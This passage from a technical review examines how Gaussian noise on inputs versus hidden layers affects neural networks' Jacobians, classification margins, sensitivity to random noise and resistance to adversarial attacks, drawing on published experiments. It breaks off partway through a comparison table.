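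The plots support the claim about frequencies better than the claim about overfitting. All ten waves belong to the target, so a network that misses the fast ones has fitted the target less well. The input noise had a variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of 0.32. Unless x was rescaled first, that is larger than the slowest wave's period of 0.2 and well outside the range where a small-noise formula should hold. The published comparison also has no run with noise on the inputs alone, so it can't show how much of the smoothing came from noise on the hidden layers.

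Camuto and colleagues also say that each layer of a noisy network learns a function of lower frequency than the layer before. This argument is less rigorous because they infer frequency from the size of the derivative, which also depends on the height of the function. The waves 2·sin(x) and sin(2x) have the same average squared slope, but the second has twice the frequency. A fall in weight norms from layer to layer could therefore mean lower frequencies or simply smaller outputs. The paper's meta-reviewer, who summed up the other reviews, noted a related problem. The Fourier terms for neighbouring layers are not independent, since each function contains the next, so it is hard to tell which layer the penalty smooths most.

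### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 assumes that the loss has derivatives of every order, but a ReLU network's loss does not. As with input noise, the formula does not account for the kinks that larger noise can reach. In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), input noise of variance 0.1 switches off the second hidden unit in about 8% of draws. Deeper layers receive noise accumulated from all earlier layers, which can push more units across their kinks.

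Smoothness alone does not determine the size of the remainder. Camuto and colleagues measured it in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, by averaging the noisy loss over about 1,000 draws of the noise and subtracting the clean loss and R. They used sigmoid networks on Boston house prices and networks with ELU units, a smoother variant of the ReLU, on CIFAR-10. At 250 random initialisations, with σ² set to 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4, R was larger than the remainder every time. They then trained ten networks for 100 steps, and the remainder stayed smaller than R in absolute value at every step.

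This test is fairly easy to pass. A remainder of 0.9 times R would pass, even though R would then miss almost half of the average effect. The published plots also stop after 100 steps and include no ReLU networks, although the sinusoid and weight-norm experiments used ReLU. Testing on early steps may favour R, because wide networks behave most like their linear approximations then, and R is exactly the penalty for such an approximation. But the second-derivative term should shrink later in training, as the fit improves.

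One reviewer of Camuto and colleagues' paper doubted that the formula would hold in practice, because each layer could compound the higher-order effects of the layers before it. The reviewer also saw no reason to regard a variance of 0.1 as small, and suggested that R might resemble the noise only in ways that any regulariser would. After seeing a plot of the remainder, the reviewer accepted that it was relatively small and recommended publication.

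The three-weight chain is linear, so additive noise does not compound in it, however many layers are added. Multiplicative noise does compound, because it multiplies the signal by a new random factor at each layer. The average squared disturbance of the output is then (1 + σ²)³ − 1 = 0.331, while the first-order sum gives 0.3, so the true penalty is 0.166 and R is 0.15. The remainder grows quickly with depth and is larger than R in a chain of 15 or more such layers.

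Camuto, Wang and colleagues prove that, for activation functions like the ReLU, additive noise leaves the activations with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's at any depth. Their bound for multiplicative noise allows heavier tails, and so more frequent large deviations, at each successive layer. The small-noise formula is therefore safer to use with additive noise.

Wei and colleagues tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, after training, which the 100-step test does not cover. They had trained it on newspaper text with half of its hidden units dropped at each step. Dropout raised its average training loss by 0.053, and their version of R accounted for 0.044 of that, or 83%. The noise from dropout at this rate is large, with a standard deviation equal to the activation itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that the next layer makes the noise smaller relative to the signal by adding up many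 units. If 100 units each have the value 1 and independent noise of standard deviation 1, their sum is 100 and the noise on it has a standard deviation of 10.

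## Does noise on every layer shrink the input Jacobian more?

At the same σ², noise on every layer probably shrinks the input Jacobian J_0 more than noise on the inputs alone, at least in small networks trained for a limited time. Camuto and colleagues argued that this should happen and published a plot that agrees. Their argument is not a proof, because a network can often reduce the hidden-layer penalties without changing J_0, and their plot compares runs with different total amounts of noise.

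### The chain-rule argument

By the chain rule, J_0 is J_k multiplied by ∂h_k/∂x, the matrix of slopes of layer k's activations with respect to the inputs. The Frobenius norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, so

‖J_0‖ ≤ ‖J_k‖ · ‖∂h_k/∂x‖

Input-only noise penalises ‖J_0‖, and all-layer noise also penalises every other ‖J_k‖. Camuto and colleagues reason that these extra penalties should also shrink J_0, so all-layer noise should produce a smaller J_0 and larger classification margins than input-only noise.

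The inequality gives only an upper bound on ‖J_0‖. In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), ‖J_1‖ is √6 and ‖∂h_1/∂x‖ is √7, so the bound is about 6.48, but the actual value of ‖J_0‖ is 4.12. Lowering ‖J_k‖ lowers the bound only if ‖∂h_k/∂x‖ does not grow enough to offset the reduction. It can grow that much in the three-weight chain, where, with σ² = 0.1, changing the weights (w_1, w_2, w_3) from (1, 1, 1) to (5, ½, ½) cuts the all-layer penalty from 0.15 to 0.094 but raises J_0 from 1 to 1.25.

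### The published plot

Camuto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with no noise, noise on the inputs, or noise on every layer. They plotted the distribution of J_0. On both data sets, noise on every layer brought J_0 closest to zero, as they had predicted.

They gave no table of norms, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. They also left the noise variance out of the plot's caption, although a related test of noise sensitivity on the same kind of network used 0.1. Their standard settings were 512 units per hidden layer, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 examples.

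Since these networks are classifiers, J_0 contains the slopes of the logits. Halving every logit halves J_0 without changing any predicted class. Camuto and colleagues also found that noise made their classifiers less confident, so some of the shrinkage may come from smaller logits rather than from a change in the boundaries between classes.

### Rescaling the layers

In a network with linear or ReLU units, the rescaling described earlier can lower the hidden-layer penalties without changing the function. Multiplying W_1 and all the hidden biases by a positive number a, and dividing W_L by a, rescales the whole network and makes every hidden activation a times as large. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the formal rule, including the biases. J_0 is unchanged, but every hidden J_k is divided by a, so the hidden-layer terms of R are divided by a².

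In the three-weight chain, changing the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (4, ½, ½) lowers the all-layer penalty from 0.15 to about 0.066 but leaves f(x) = x and the input Jacobian J_0 = 1 unchanged. The weights (10, 1, 0.1) also leave both unchanged and lower the penalty to 0.051, of which the input term is 0.05.

Increasing a makes the hidden terms arbitrarily small. The clean loss plus R therefore has the same lower limit with input noise and all-layer noise, although all-layer noise never reaches it. This result holds without the small-noise formula, because the rescaling is equivalent to dividing the standard deviation of the hidden noise by a.

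In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) tested such rescaling on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST. Rescaling made the networks more sensitive to noise on the weights but not to noise on the inputs. A network's tolerance of input noise is therefore a poor predictor of its tolerance of internal noise.

### What the best fit looks like

The chain is simple enough that we can calculate the J_0 each noise placement leads to. Camuto and colleagues do not treat this case, but the result follows from their formula for squared error. Let the target be y = x, with E[x²] = 1 and σ² = 0.1, and write p for the product w_3w_2w_1, which is also J_0. The clean loss is ½(p − 1)².

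With input-only noise, the total to minimise is

½(p − 1)² + 0.05p²

Setting the derivative to zero gives p − 1 + 0.1p = 0, so J_0 = 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

With all-layer noise and three equal weights w, the total is

½(w³ − 1)² + 0.05(w⁶ + w⁴ + w²)

It is lowest at w ≈ 0.936, which gives J_0 = w³ ≈ 0.820. The hidden-layer terms have reduced J_0 further, as expected from the chain-rule argument.

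But the loss doesn't require the weights to be equal. For any fixed p, making w_1 large and w_3 small brings the two hidden terms arbitrarily close to zero, leaving the expression for input-only noise. The best J_0 then approaches 0.909 again, so the difference between 0.909 and 0.820 came entirely from holding the weights equal.

### What limits rescaling

Real training rarely leaves the weights free to grow without limit. Weight decay makes it costly for w_1 to grow, so some of the hidden-layer penalty remains and continues to act on J_0. Adding ½λ(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²) to the chain's loss, and letting the three weights differ, gives these best fits:

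| Weight decay λ | J_0 with input-only noise | J_0 with all-layer noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.747 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.871 |
| 0.001 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| 0 | 0.909 | approaches 0.909 |

All-layer noise shrinks J_0 more here, but the difference narrows as weight decay weakens. At λ = 0.01, the weights under all-layer noise are about 1.90, 1.23 and 0.37. They decrease towards the output, so rescaling could also explain the ordering of weight norms that Camuto and colleagues found in their six-layer networks.

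Short training can have a similar effect, because rescaling takes time. Suppose the chain starts at (1, 1, 1) and training follows the gradient of the average noisy loss in very small steps. With input-only noise, the three weights stay equal and J_0 settles at 0.909. With all-layer noise, J_0 first falls to about 0.83, because all three weights can shrink quickly. Then w_1 slowly grows while w_3 goes on shrinking, and J_0 climbs back towards 0.909. At a learning rate of 0.001, the low point comes after roughly 1,400 steps, but J_0 needs about 20,000 to get halfway back. Anyone who stopped in between would find a smaller J_0 under all-layer noise, even with no weight decay. (These times are for the chain and do not carry over to larger networks.)

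Minibatch noise, the randomness from using a small group of examples for each training step, can also counteract rescaling. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) study losses that stay the same when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down. If training follows the exact gradient of such a loss in tiny steps, the difference between the two layers' squared norms never changes. Minibatch noise moves the layers towards a balance at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and weight decay adds to this effect. When they trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on synthetic data, its two layers' norms became roughly equal.

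Their result covers input noise, since a noisy input is just another input. Noise on the hidden layers breaks the symmetry that the result relies on, so in all-layer training the tendency towards balance competes with the advantage of larger activations. In Camuto and colleagues' settings, the learning rate divided by the batch size is only about 0.000002, and they list no weight decay. The extra shrinkage in their plot therefore seems more likely to come from a slow start to rescaling than from a balance enforced by minibatches, but this is a guess without those networks' weight norms.

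Normalisation layers can block rescaling completely. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each unit's values so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) notes that scaling up the weights and bias that feed into such a unit together therefore has no effect on its output. But a normalisation layer usually ends by multiplying each value by a learned gain. If the noise comes after the gain, training can raise the gain instead of the weights. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) add noise before the gain and scale it to the spread of each channel's values, so the gain enlarges the signal and the noise together.

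Multiplicative noise has the same property because it scales with the activations. In the chain, noise of variance 0.1 at all three points gives a best J_0 of 1/1.331, or about 0.751, however the weights are divided among the layers. The same noise on the input alone gives 0.909, as before. The claim that all-layer noise shrinks J_0 more at equal σ² is therefore much safer for multiplicative noise than for additive noise.

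A sigmoid's output cannot exceed 1, so larger weights cannot enlarge its activations indefinitely. But a wide network can still reduce the harm from hidden noise by duplicating units. If n units compute the same value and each has 1/n of the original outgoing weight, the function is unchanged, but the variance that their independent noise adds to the output falls by a factor of n. This works with any activation function and with either additive or multiplicative noise, provided the layer has spare units.

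Noise on the weights would be harder to avoid by rescaling. Braun and colleagues show that, in linear networks with one hidden layer, it penalises the size of both the hidden activations and the output weights. Scaling up the activations and scaling down the output weights therefore reduces the penalty only up to a point. Additive noise on the hidden activations penalises only the size of the output weights.

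### Signs of rescaling in practice

The clearest signs that networks enlarge their activations in this way come from recent generative models. Many of these use an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the data into a list of numbers called latents and a decoder reconstructs the data from them. Adding noise to the latents during training means adding noise to a hidden layer.

In *Perceptually Aligning Representations of Music via Noise-Augmented Autoencoders* (2025), Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues point out that an encoder can learn to increase the variance of its latents, which makes the added noise matter less. They prevented this by fixing the variance with layer normalisation.

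*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports this kind of growth in a text autoencoder. Without noise at the decoder's input, the variance of the latents collapsed towards zero, because small latents reduced another part of the loss, which came from a diffusion model trained on them. Adding noise made the variance grow. At a noise standard deviation of 4, however, the diffusion loss outweighed this effect, and the decoder could no longer reconstruct the text accurately. A score out of 100 for how closely generated text resembled real text fell from 89.1 at a standard deviation of 3 to 0.4 at 4.

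For images, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, compared adding noise to the latents with using a mixture, (1 − τ) times the latents plus τ times the noise, where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixture improved the generated images with both generators they tried, while additive noise helped only one. They suggest that the original signal can remain dominant under additive noise. They measured image quality and not the size of the latents, so their comparison is weaker evidence for rescaling than the text experiment. None of the three studies measured J_0.

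### Equal σ² means more noise in total

Even without any rescaling, all-layer noise has an advantage in a comparison at equal σ² because it adds noise at more points. In the chain with all weights at 1 and σ² = 0.1, the output variance is 0.1 with input-only noise and 0.3 with all-layer noise. Raising σ² on the input to 0.3 gives the input-only run the same output variance, and its best J_0 is then 1/1.3, or about 0.769, which is smaller than the 0.820 that all-layer noise produced with equal weights. Which placement shrinks J_0 more therefore depends on whether σ² or the total disturbance is held equal.

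An input-only run with σ² ≈ 0.22 gives 0.820, so increasing the noise on the data is enough to get a smaller J_0 in the chain, without adding noise to the hidden layers. The same is true of multiplicative noise, where a variance of 0.331 on the input alone gives the same result as a variance of 0.1 at all three points.

The networks in the published plot also had noise at three points, the input and two hidden layers. He initialisation chooses the starting weights of a ReLU network so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. With this initialisation, ‖J_0‖, ‖J_1‖ and ‖J_2‖ start out about equal, so all-layer noise begins with about three times the disturbance of input-only noise. The plot doesn't include an input-only run with a larger σ², so it doesn't show how much of the extra shrinkage comes from this larger disturbance.

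### What a fair comparison would need

Matching the total disturbance is awkward because it depends on the weights, which change during training. It is more practical to train networks with each noise placement at many values of σ², record their final clean training loss and average ‖J_0‖², and see which placement gives the smaller J_0 among networks that fit the training data equally well. Matching the fit also avoids counting a network as smoother merely because it has learned less.

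In an idealised case, input-only noise cannot lose this comparison. Let L be the clean training loss and S the average of ‖J_0‖² over the training examples. Suppose that training with input noise finds the weights that minimise L + ½σ²S, and call the values there L* and S*. Then every other network satisfies

L + ½σ²S ≥ L* + ½σ²S*

Any network that fits at least as well, so that L ≤ L*, must have an average squared Jacobian S of at least S*, however it was trained.

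This guarantee covers squared error, noise small enough for the Jacobian penalty to be accurate, and training that reaches the true minimum. All-layer noise could still shrink J_0 more where those conditions fail. For instance, real training may stop well short of the minimum, and the extra noise might lead it to better weights. With cross-entropy, input noise penalises a weighted version of J_0 that is small wherever the classifier is confident, so minimising it need not minimise ‖J_0‖. The guarantee also applies only at the training examples, and J_0 on test data could behave differently. These are good reasons to run the comparison, but the chain-rule argument addresses none of them.

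Published experiments have used parts of this design. Poole and colleagues fixed the input noise variance at 0.1 in their MNIST experiment and chose the hidden noise variance by cross-validation. This avoided using the same σ² on every layer, but the experiment had no input-only run. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* keeps the variance per unit the same when it compares noise of different shapes, and freezes the weights up to and including the noisy layer so that training can't enlarge the activations relative to the noise. But freezing those layers also fixes ∂h_k/∂x, so the experiment can't show how J_0 changes when the whole network trains with noise. When the noise variances are learned, they can shrink towards zero, which has much the same effect as rescaling.

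Measuring the size of J_0 is practical even in large models. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖J_0v‖² is exactly ‖J_0‖². Software can compute J_0v without building the full matrix, and a modest number of random draws gives a good estimate.

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (August 2026) used this method on models that predict how a scene will change in response to actions. The Jacobian was that of the predicted representation with respect to the observation, taken through the encoder and the predicted steps. Its squared norm was lower in every task when the models were trained with Gaussian noise on the observations, and a direct test with small perturbations was consistent with this. The experiment did not test noise on the hidden layers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured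 J_0 under both placements, so the 2020 plot is still the only direct comparison.

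## Does a smaller Jacobian mean larger margins and less sensitivity to random noise?

A smaller Jacobian does not by itself mean larger margins and less sensitivity to random noise. An image's classification margin is its distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. That distance depends on both the gap between the logits and how fast they change, and training with noise tends to reduce both. In the one published comparison, networks trained with noise on every layer lost accuracy most slowly as the test images got noisier. This is better evidence for larger margins than the size of J_0, but it is still indirect.

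### The margin bound

Suppose a classifier gives class A the highest logit at an input x. Its prediction changes to class B where the gap z_A − z_B reaches zero. If the gap shrank at a constant rate, the shortest distance to that point would be

d = (z_A − z_B) / ‖∇z_A − ∇z_B‖

where ∇z_A is the row of J_0 that belongs to class A. The estimated margin is the smallest such d over all the other classes.

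Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, replaced the denominator with the norm of the whole Jacobian. The squared length of the difference between two rows is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and so at most 2‖J_0‖². This gives

estimated margin ≥ (top logit − runner-up) / (√2 ‖J_0‖)

Camuto and colleagues rely on this bound when they argue that noise on every layer, by shrinking J_0, produces larger margins.

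In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), the logits are 4 and 3 and their slopes differ by (−1, 2), so d = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. This is the true margin, since the nearest point on the boundary is (1.2, 0.6). The bound gives only 0.17, because ‖J_0‖ is √17.

Both formulas are first-order, so they use the slopes at x and ignore any change in slope on the way to the boundary. At x = (1, 3) the gap is 4 and d is 2.83, but the second hidden unit switches on along the way, and the boundary at (2, 1) is only 2.24 away. The error can be much larger. The staircase function from the section on input noise is almost flat at every training point, so the bound gives it a very large margin, however close the next step is. Jakubovitz and Giryes's result is therefore a lower bound on an estimate of the margin, and the true margin can be smaller than the bound.

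Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved a bound on the true margin. They use the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector and is never larger than the Frobenius norm. In the notation used here, their bound is

margin ≥ (top output − runner-up) / (√2 × largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within the margin)

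Sokolić and colleagues' definition of the score has √2 where the proof needs 1/√2. They work with softmax probabilities, but the result also holds for logits. The bound is hard to use because it depends on the largest norm within a region whose size is the margin, which is unknown. In practice, they penalised the Jacobian at the training points.

The Jacobian's size at the training points can be a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, with each row of weights scaled to a fixed length. As they added layers, the Jacobian's largest spectral norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

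### Smaller logits, same boundaries

Halving every logit halves both the gap and the Jacobian norm J_0 but doesn't move the decision boundaries. For example, a gap of 10 and a norm of 5 give a bound of 10/(√2 × 5) = 1.41, and halving both leaves the bound unchanged. A smaller J_0 is therefore evidence of a larger margin only if the gap has shrunk proportionally less.

Noise can shrink the logits in this way. For example, a training set might have one example at x = 1 and one of the other class at x = −1, with wx + b as the gap between the two logits. When both examples receive noise of variance σ², the gap that minimises the average cross-entropy loss is 2x/σ². Its slope is 20 at σ² = 0.1 and only 2 at σ² = 1, but the boundary is at x = 0 in both cases, so the margin stays at 1.

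Noise does help to position the boundary in this example. Without it, any boundary between the two points gives a loss near zero if w is large enough, whereas with noise the loss is lowest when the boundary is at the midpoint. Once the boundary is there, more noise makes the classifier less confident without making the margin any larger. Some of the shrinkage in Camuto and colleagues' plot of J_0 may be of this kind, but we can't tell how much because the plot doesn't show the gaps.

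Scaling doesn't affect the ratio in the bound, but adding the same function to every logit does, because it changes J_0 without changing any prediction. For example, if we subtract the average of the tiny network's two logits from each logit, ‖J_0‖ at x = (1, 1) falls from 4.12 to 1.58 and the bound rises from 0.17 to 0.447. The distance d avoids this problem because it uses the difference between the slopes.

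Measured margins tend to grow when J_0 shrinks, though not in proportion. Jakubovitz and Giryes took a network trained on MNIST and continued training with a penalty on J_0. The average ‖J_0‖ fell from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4. They estimated the distance to the boundary with DeepFool, an algorithm that repeats the first-order step until the predicted class changes. The average distance, as a fraction of the length of the input, rose from 0.207 to 0.342, a factor of 1.7. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data, raised the distance to 0.224 and left the average ‖J_0‖ at 0.141.

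### How noise sensitivity depends on the margin

Accuracy on noisy test images is a better indicator than J_0, because rescaling the logits cannot change it. For a linear classifier with two classes, the share of noisy copies of an input that keep their predicted class is

Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), noise of variance 0.1 therefore changes the prediction in about 8% of draws. With more classes, one has to allow for noisy copies that cross several boundaries at once. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the formula for that case, which depends on the same ratios of gap to slope.

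For a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the formula's estimates were close to the results from 10,000 noisy copies of each image when σ was small. They were less accurate at larger σ, where the slopes at the clean image no longer describe how the network behaves around it. Averaging the logits and slopes over a few noisy copies improved the estimates. The averaged version also stayed accurate up to larger σ in networks trained with a stronger penalty on the input gradient, which is consistent with such training making a network closer to linear.

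The predicted probability of the top class was the worst estimator tested. It depends on the gap, but not on σ or the slopes. So the drop in confidence that noise training causes isn't a sign that the network has become more sensitive to noise, just as a smaller J_0 isn't a sign that it has become less sensitive.

The ratio is also quick to measure. For 50 images, the first-order formula took Han and colleagues two seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 20 minutes for the noisy copies. Anyone who has already computed J_0 for two noise placements could report d with almost no extra computation.

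### The published test

Camuto and colleagues tested noise sensitivity directly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained networks with two hidden layers in four ways: without noise, with noise on the inputs, with noise on every layer, and with the explicit regulariser R in place of noise. The training noise had a variance of 0.1. They then added noise of increasing variance to the test images. On both data sets, accuracy fell most slowly for the networks trained with all-layer noise or with R.

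The networks trained with R were trained without noisy images, so their tolerance of noise must come from the penalty on the slopes. If the boundaries are nearly flat on the scale of the noise, a slower fall in accuracy also means that many images are further from a boundary, as Camuto and colleagues conclude.

But the test did not measure distances. Accuracy in noise is an average over many images and also depends on how the boundaries curve and on the accuracy without noise. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same class loses no accuracy when noise is added. Like the plot of J_0, the test compared the two placements only at equal σ², which favours all-layer noise. The error bars show variation between batches of test images, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same order.

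Tolerance of Gaussian noise can also be quite specific to that noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with noise on the inputs. On test images with Gaussian noise, its accuracy averaged 67.5% over five noise levels, compared with 40.3% for the same network trained without noise. When the noisy images were saved as JPEG files, the accuracies were 40.3% and 36.6% respectively, so compression removed most of the advantage even though it changes the noise only subtly.

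A network can also learn to tolerate noise on its training images without tolerating it on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### From errors in noise to distance

For a linear classifier, one can work backwards from the error rate in noise to the margin. If noise of standard deviation σ changes the prediction in a fraction μ of draws, then

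d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.316, as in Camuto and colleagues' training, and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.316 ≈ 0.74 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.316 × √3,072 ≈ 17.5. The classifier's prediction stays the same under 99% of random changes of length 17.5, but a change of length 0.74 directly towards the boundary is enough to alter it.

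The two lengths differ so much because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the classification; the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary. The perpendicular part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to boundaries with small enough curvature. For these, the random noise needed to change the classifier's output is about √n times as long as the margin, where n is the number of input dimensions.

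Ford and colleagues tested this relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They also looked for the nearest misclassified point with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss. For most images, the distance to this point was close to what the linear formula predicts from σ, including in networks trained with input noise.

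Noise training raised both the tolerated σ and the distance, but it had a greater effect on σ. Adversarial training had a greater effect on the distance. The gain in noise tolerance can therefore overstate the gain in margin for exactly the kind of training that Camuto and colleagues compared. (The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not record larger margins.)

The nearest boundary may also belong to a class other than the one being tested. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the linear formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. A search for that class found a boundary at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

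Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, at least half of the noisy images must be within 0.74 of a misclassified point. Moving errors farther than this from most noisy images therefore requires a lower error rate in noise. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a larger distance, because a very thin region of errors can lie close to an image and still contain almost none of its noisy copies.

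The theorem also does not cover distances from clean images. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the usual pattern. It resisted small worst-case changes better than an ordinary network but did no better under random noise.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested the link again. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based attack changed the predicted class for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to a given multiple of the attack's length. At twice the length, at least one random change succeeded for 0.17% of the images. At five times the length the figure was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%. (These are medians over the pairs of classes.)

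They also prove that, for a flat boundary at distance d, a random point in a ball of radius r around the image is on the wrong side with probability at most

½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

With n = 3,072 and r = 10d, this probability is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should succeed for fewer than one image in 5,000, far below the measured 41%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack, which measured distance along a single direction, missed the nearest boundary. If the attack typically overshot by about 60%, that would explain the figure at this length. The experiment supports the general claim that random noise rarely reaches nearby errors, but it does not confirm the flat-boundary formula.

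Sutton and colleagues also report that training with random noise barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. Neither study added noise to the hidden layers, so neither shows whether all-layer noise increases the distance to the boundary more than input noise does.

A larger margin is also not always better, since an image that is truly close to another class should have a small one. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary between the classes. After ordinary training, they could find small changes that caused errors almost everywhere, often on images that a person would find easy. After training with Gaussian noise, there were far fewer such errors, and most of the remaining ones were close to the correct boundary.

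## Does either kind of noise protect against adversarial attacks?

Training with Gaussian noise does little to stop strong adversarial attacks if the noise is turned off at test time. Leaving it on makes attacks harder, and in some tests noise on hidden layers works better than noise on the inputs alone. But part of this protection comes from the noise giving attackers misleading gradients, and it shrinks or disappears when they average the gradients over many noise samples. The exception is randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs at test time and comes with a proof of robustness.

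### How noise misleads an attacker

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute how the loss changes with each input value. A gradient-based attack moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, within a size limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

A network trained with noise but run without it is deterministic at test time, so an attacker can compute exact gradients. With test-time noise, each gradient comes from one random draw and may point the wrong way. In the tiny network at x = (1, 1), an attacker can close the gap between the two logits by raising the first input and lowering the second. If the noise switches off the second hidden unit, the gradient instead points towards lowering both inputs. With input noise of variance 1, this happens in more than a quarter of draws. An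 attack can therefore fail even when a small change would fool the network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as one of several ways a defence can hide useful gradients without removing the weakness. To attack random networks, they use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws of the noise and follows the result. This works because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. In the tiny network, the slopes of the gap are −1 and 2 without noise and average −0.42 and 1.59 with noise of variance 1, so the averaged gradient has the right sign for both inputs.

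Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six completely and one partly. Two of the broken defences used randomness at test time. One dropped activations at random, and the other randomly resized and padded the image. Both fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD, which did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

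Small noise misleads an attacker less because it leaves most ReLU units on the same side of zero, which barely changes the network's gradients. A defence that relies on misleading the attacker therefore needs fairly large noise, and the network usually has to train with that noise to stay accurate.

### Noise before every convolution

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) tested all-layer noise that stays on after training. Its method, Random Self-Ensemble, adds Gaussian noise before every convolution, the main operation in an image network. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 at the later layers. After training, the method runs each image through the network many times and averages the predicted probabilities.

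The table gives the accuracy of a VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack. This attack minimises the squared size of the change to the image plus c times a measure of how far the network is from an error, so a larger c allows larger changes. The experiment used a version of the attack adapted to account for the network's randomness.

| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
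|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |
| Train-only input noise with a modified ReLU | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| No defence | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The train-only network did better than the undefended one, so training noise may offer some protection against small changes. But comparing that network with Random Self-Ensemble isn't a fair test of where to add noise, because it also used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05, had a different activation function, and ran without noise after training.

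An ablation by Liu and colleagues separates the effects of noise in training and noise in use more cleanly by removing each in turn. When they added noise only in training, accuracy under weaker attacks was lower than with noise in both. When they added it only in use, accuracy fell to about 20% even without an attack. The noise in use therefore contributed to the protection, but only a network trained with noise of this size could tolerate it.

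Averaging the predictions from several noisy runs also helps. Suppose two runs give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and 0.5. The average of their losses is 0.40, but the loss of their average probability, 0.7, is 0.36. Training on noisy losses therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. In the experiments, averaging 50 runs gave about 8% higher accuracy than a single run under weaker attacks. Under very strong attacks, averaging did worse than a single run, perhaps because most runs were then wrong and a single run could still be right by luck.

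Adversarial training does poorly in the table because it used one-step FGSM examples. Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial training with PGD, which did slightly better than their method, Random Self-Ensemble, but took about ten times as long to train.

### Noise on the image or before every layer

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the most direct test of placement. They used the same VGG-16 design on CIFAR-10, kept the noise on in both training and use, and attacked with C&W. They compared four settings:

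| Standard deviation on the image | Standard deviation before later convolutions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

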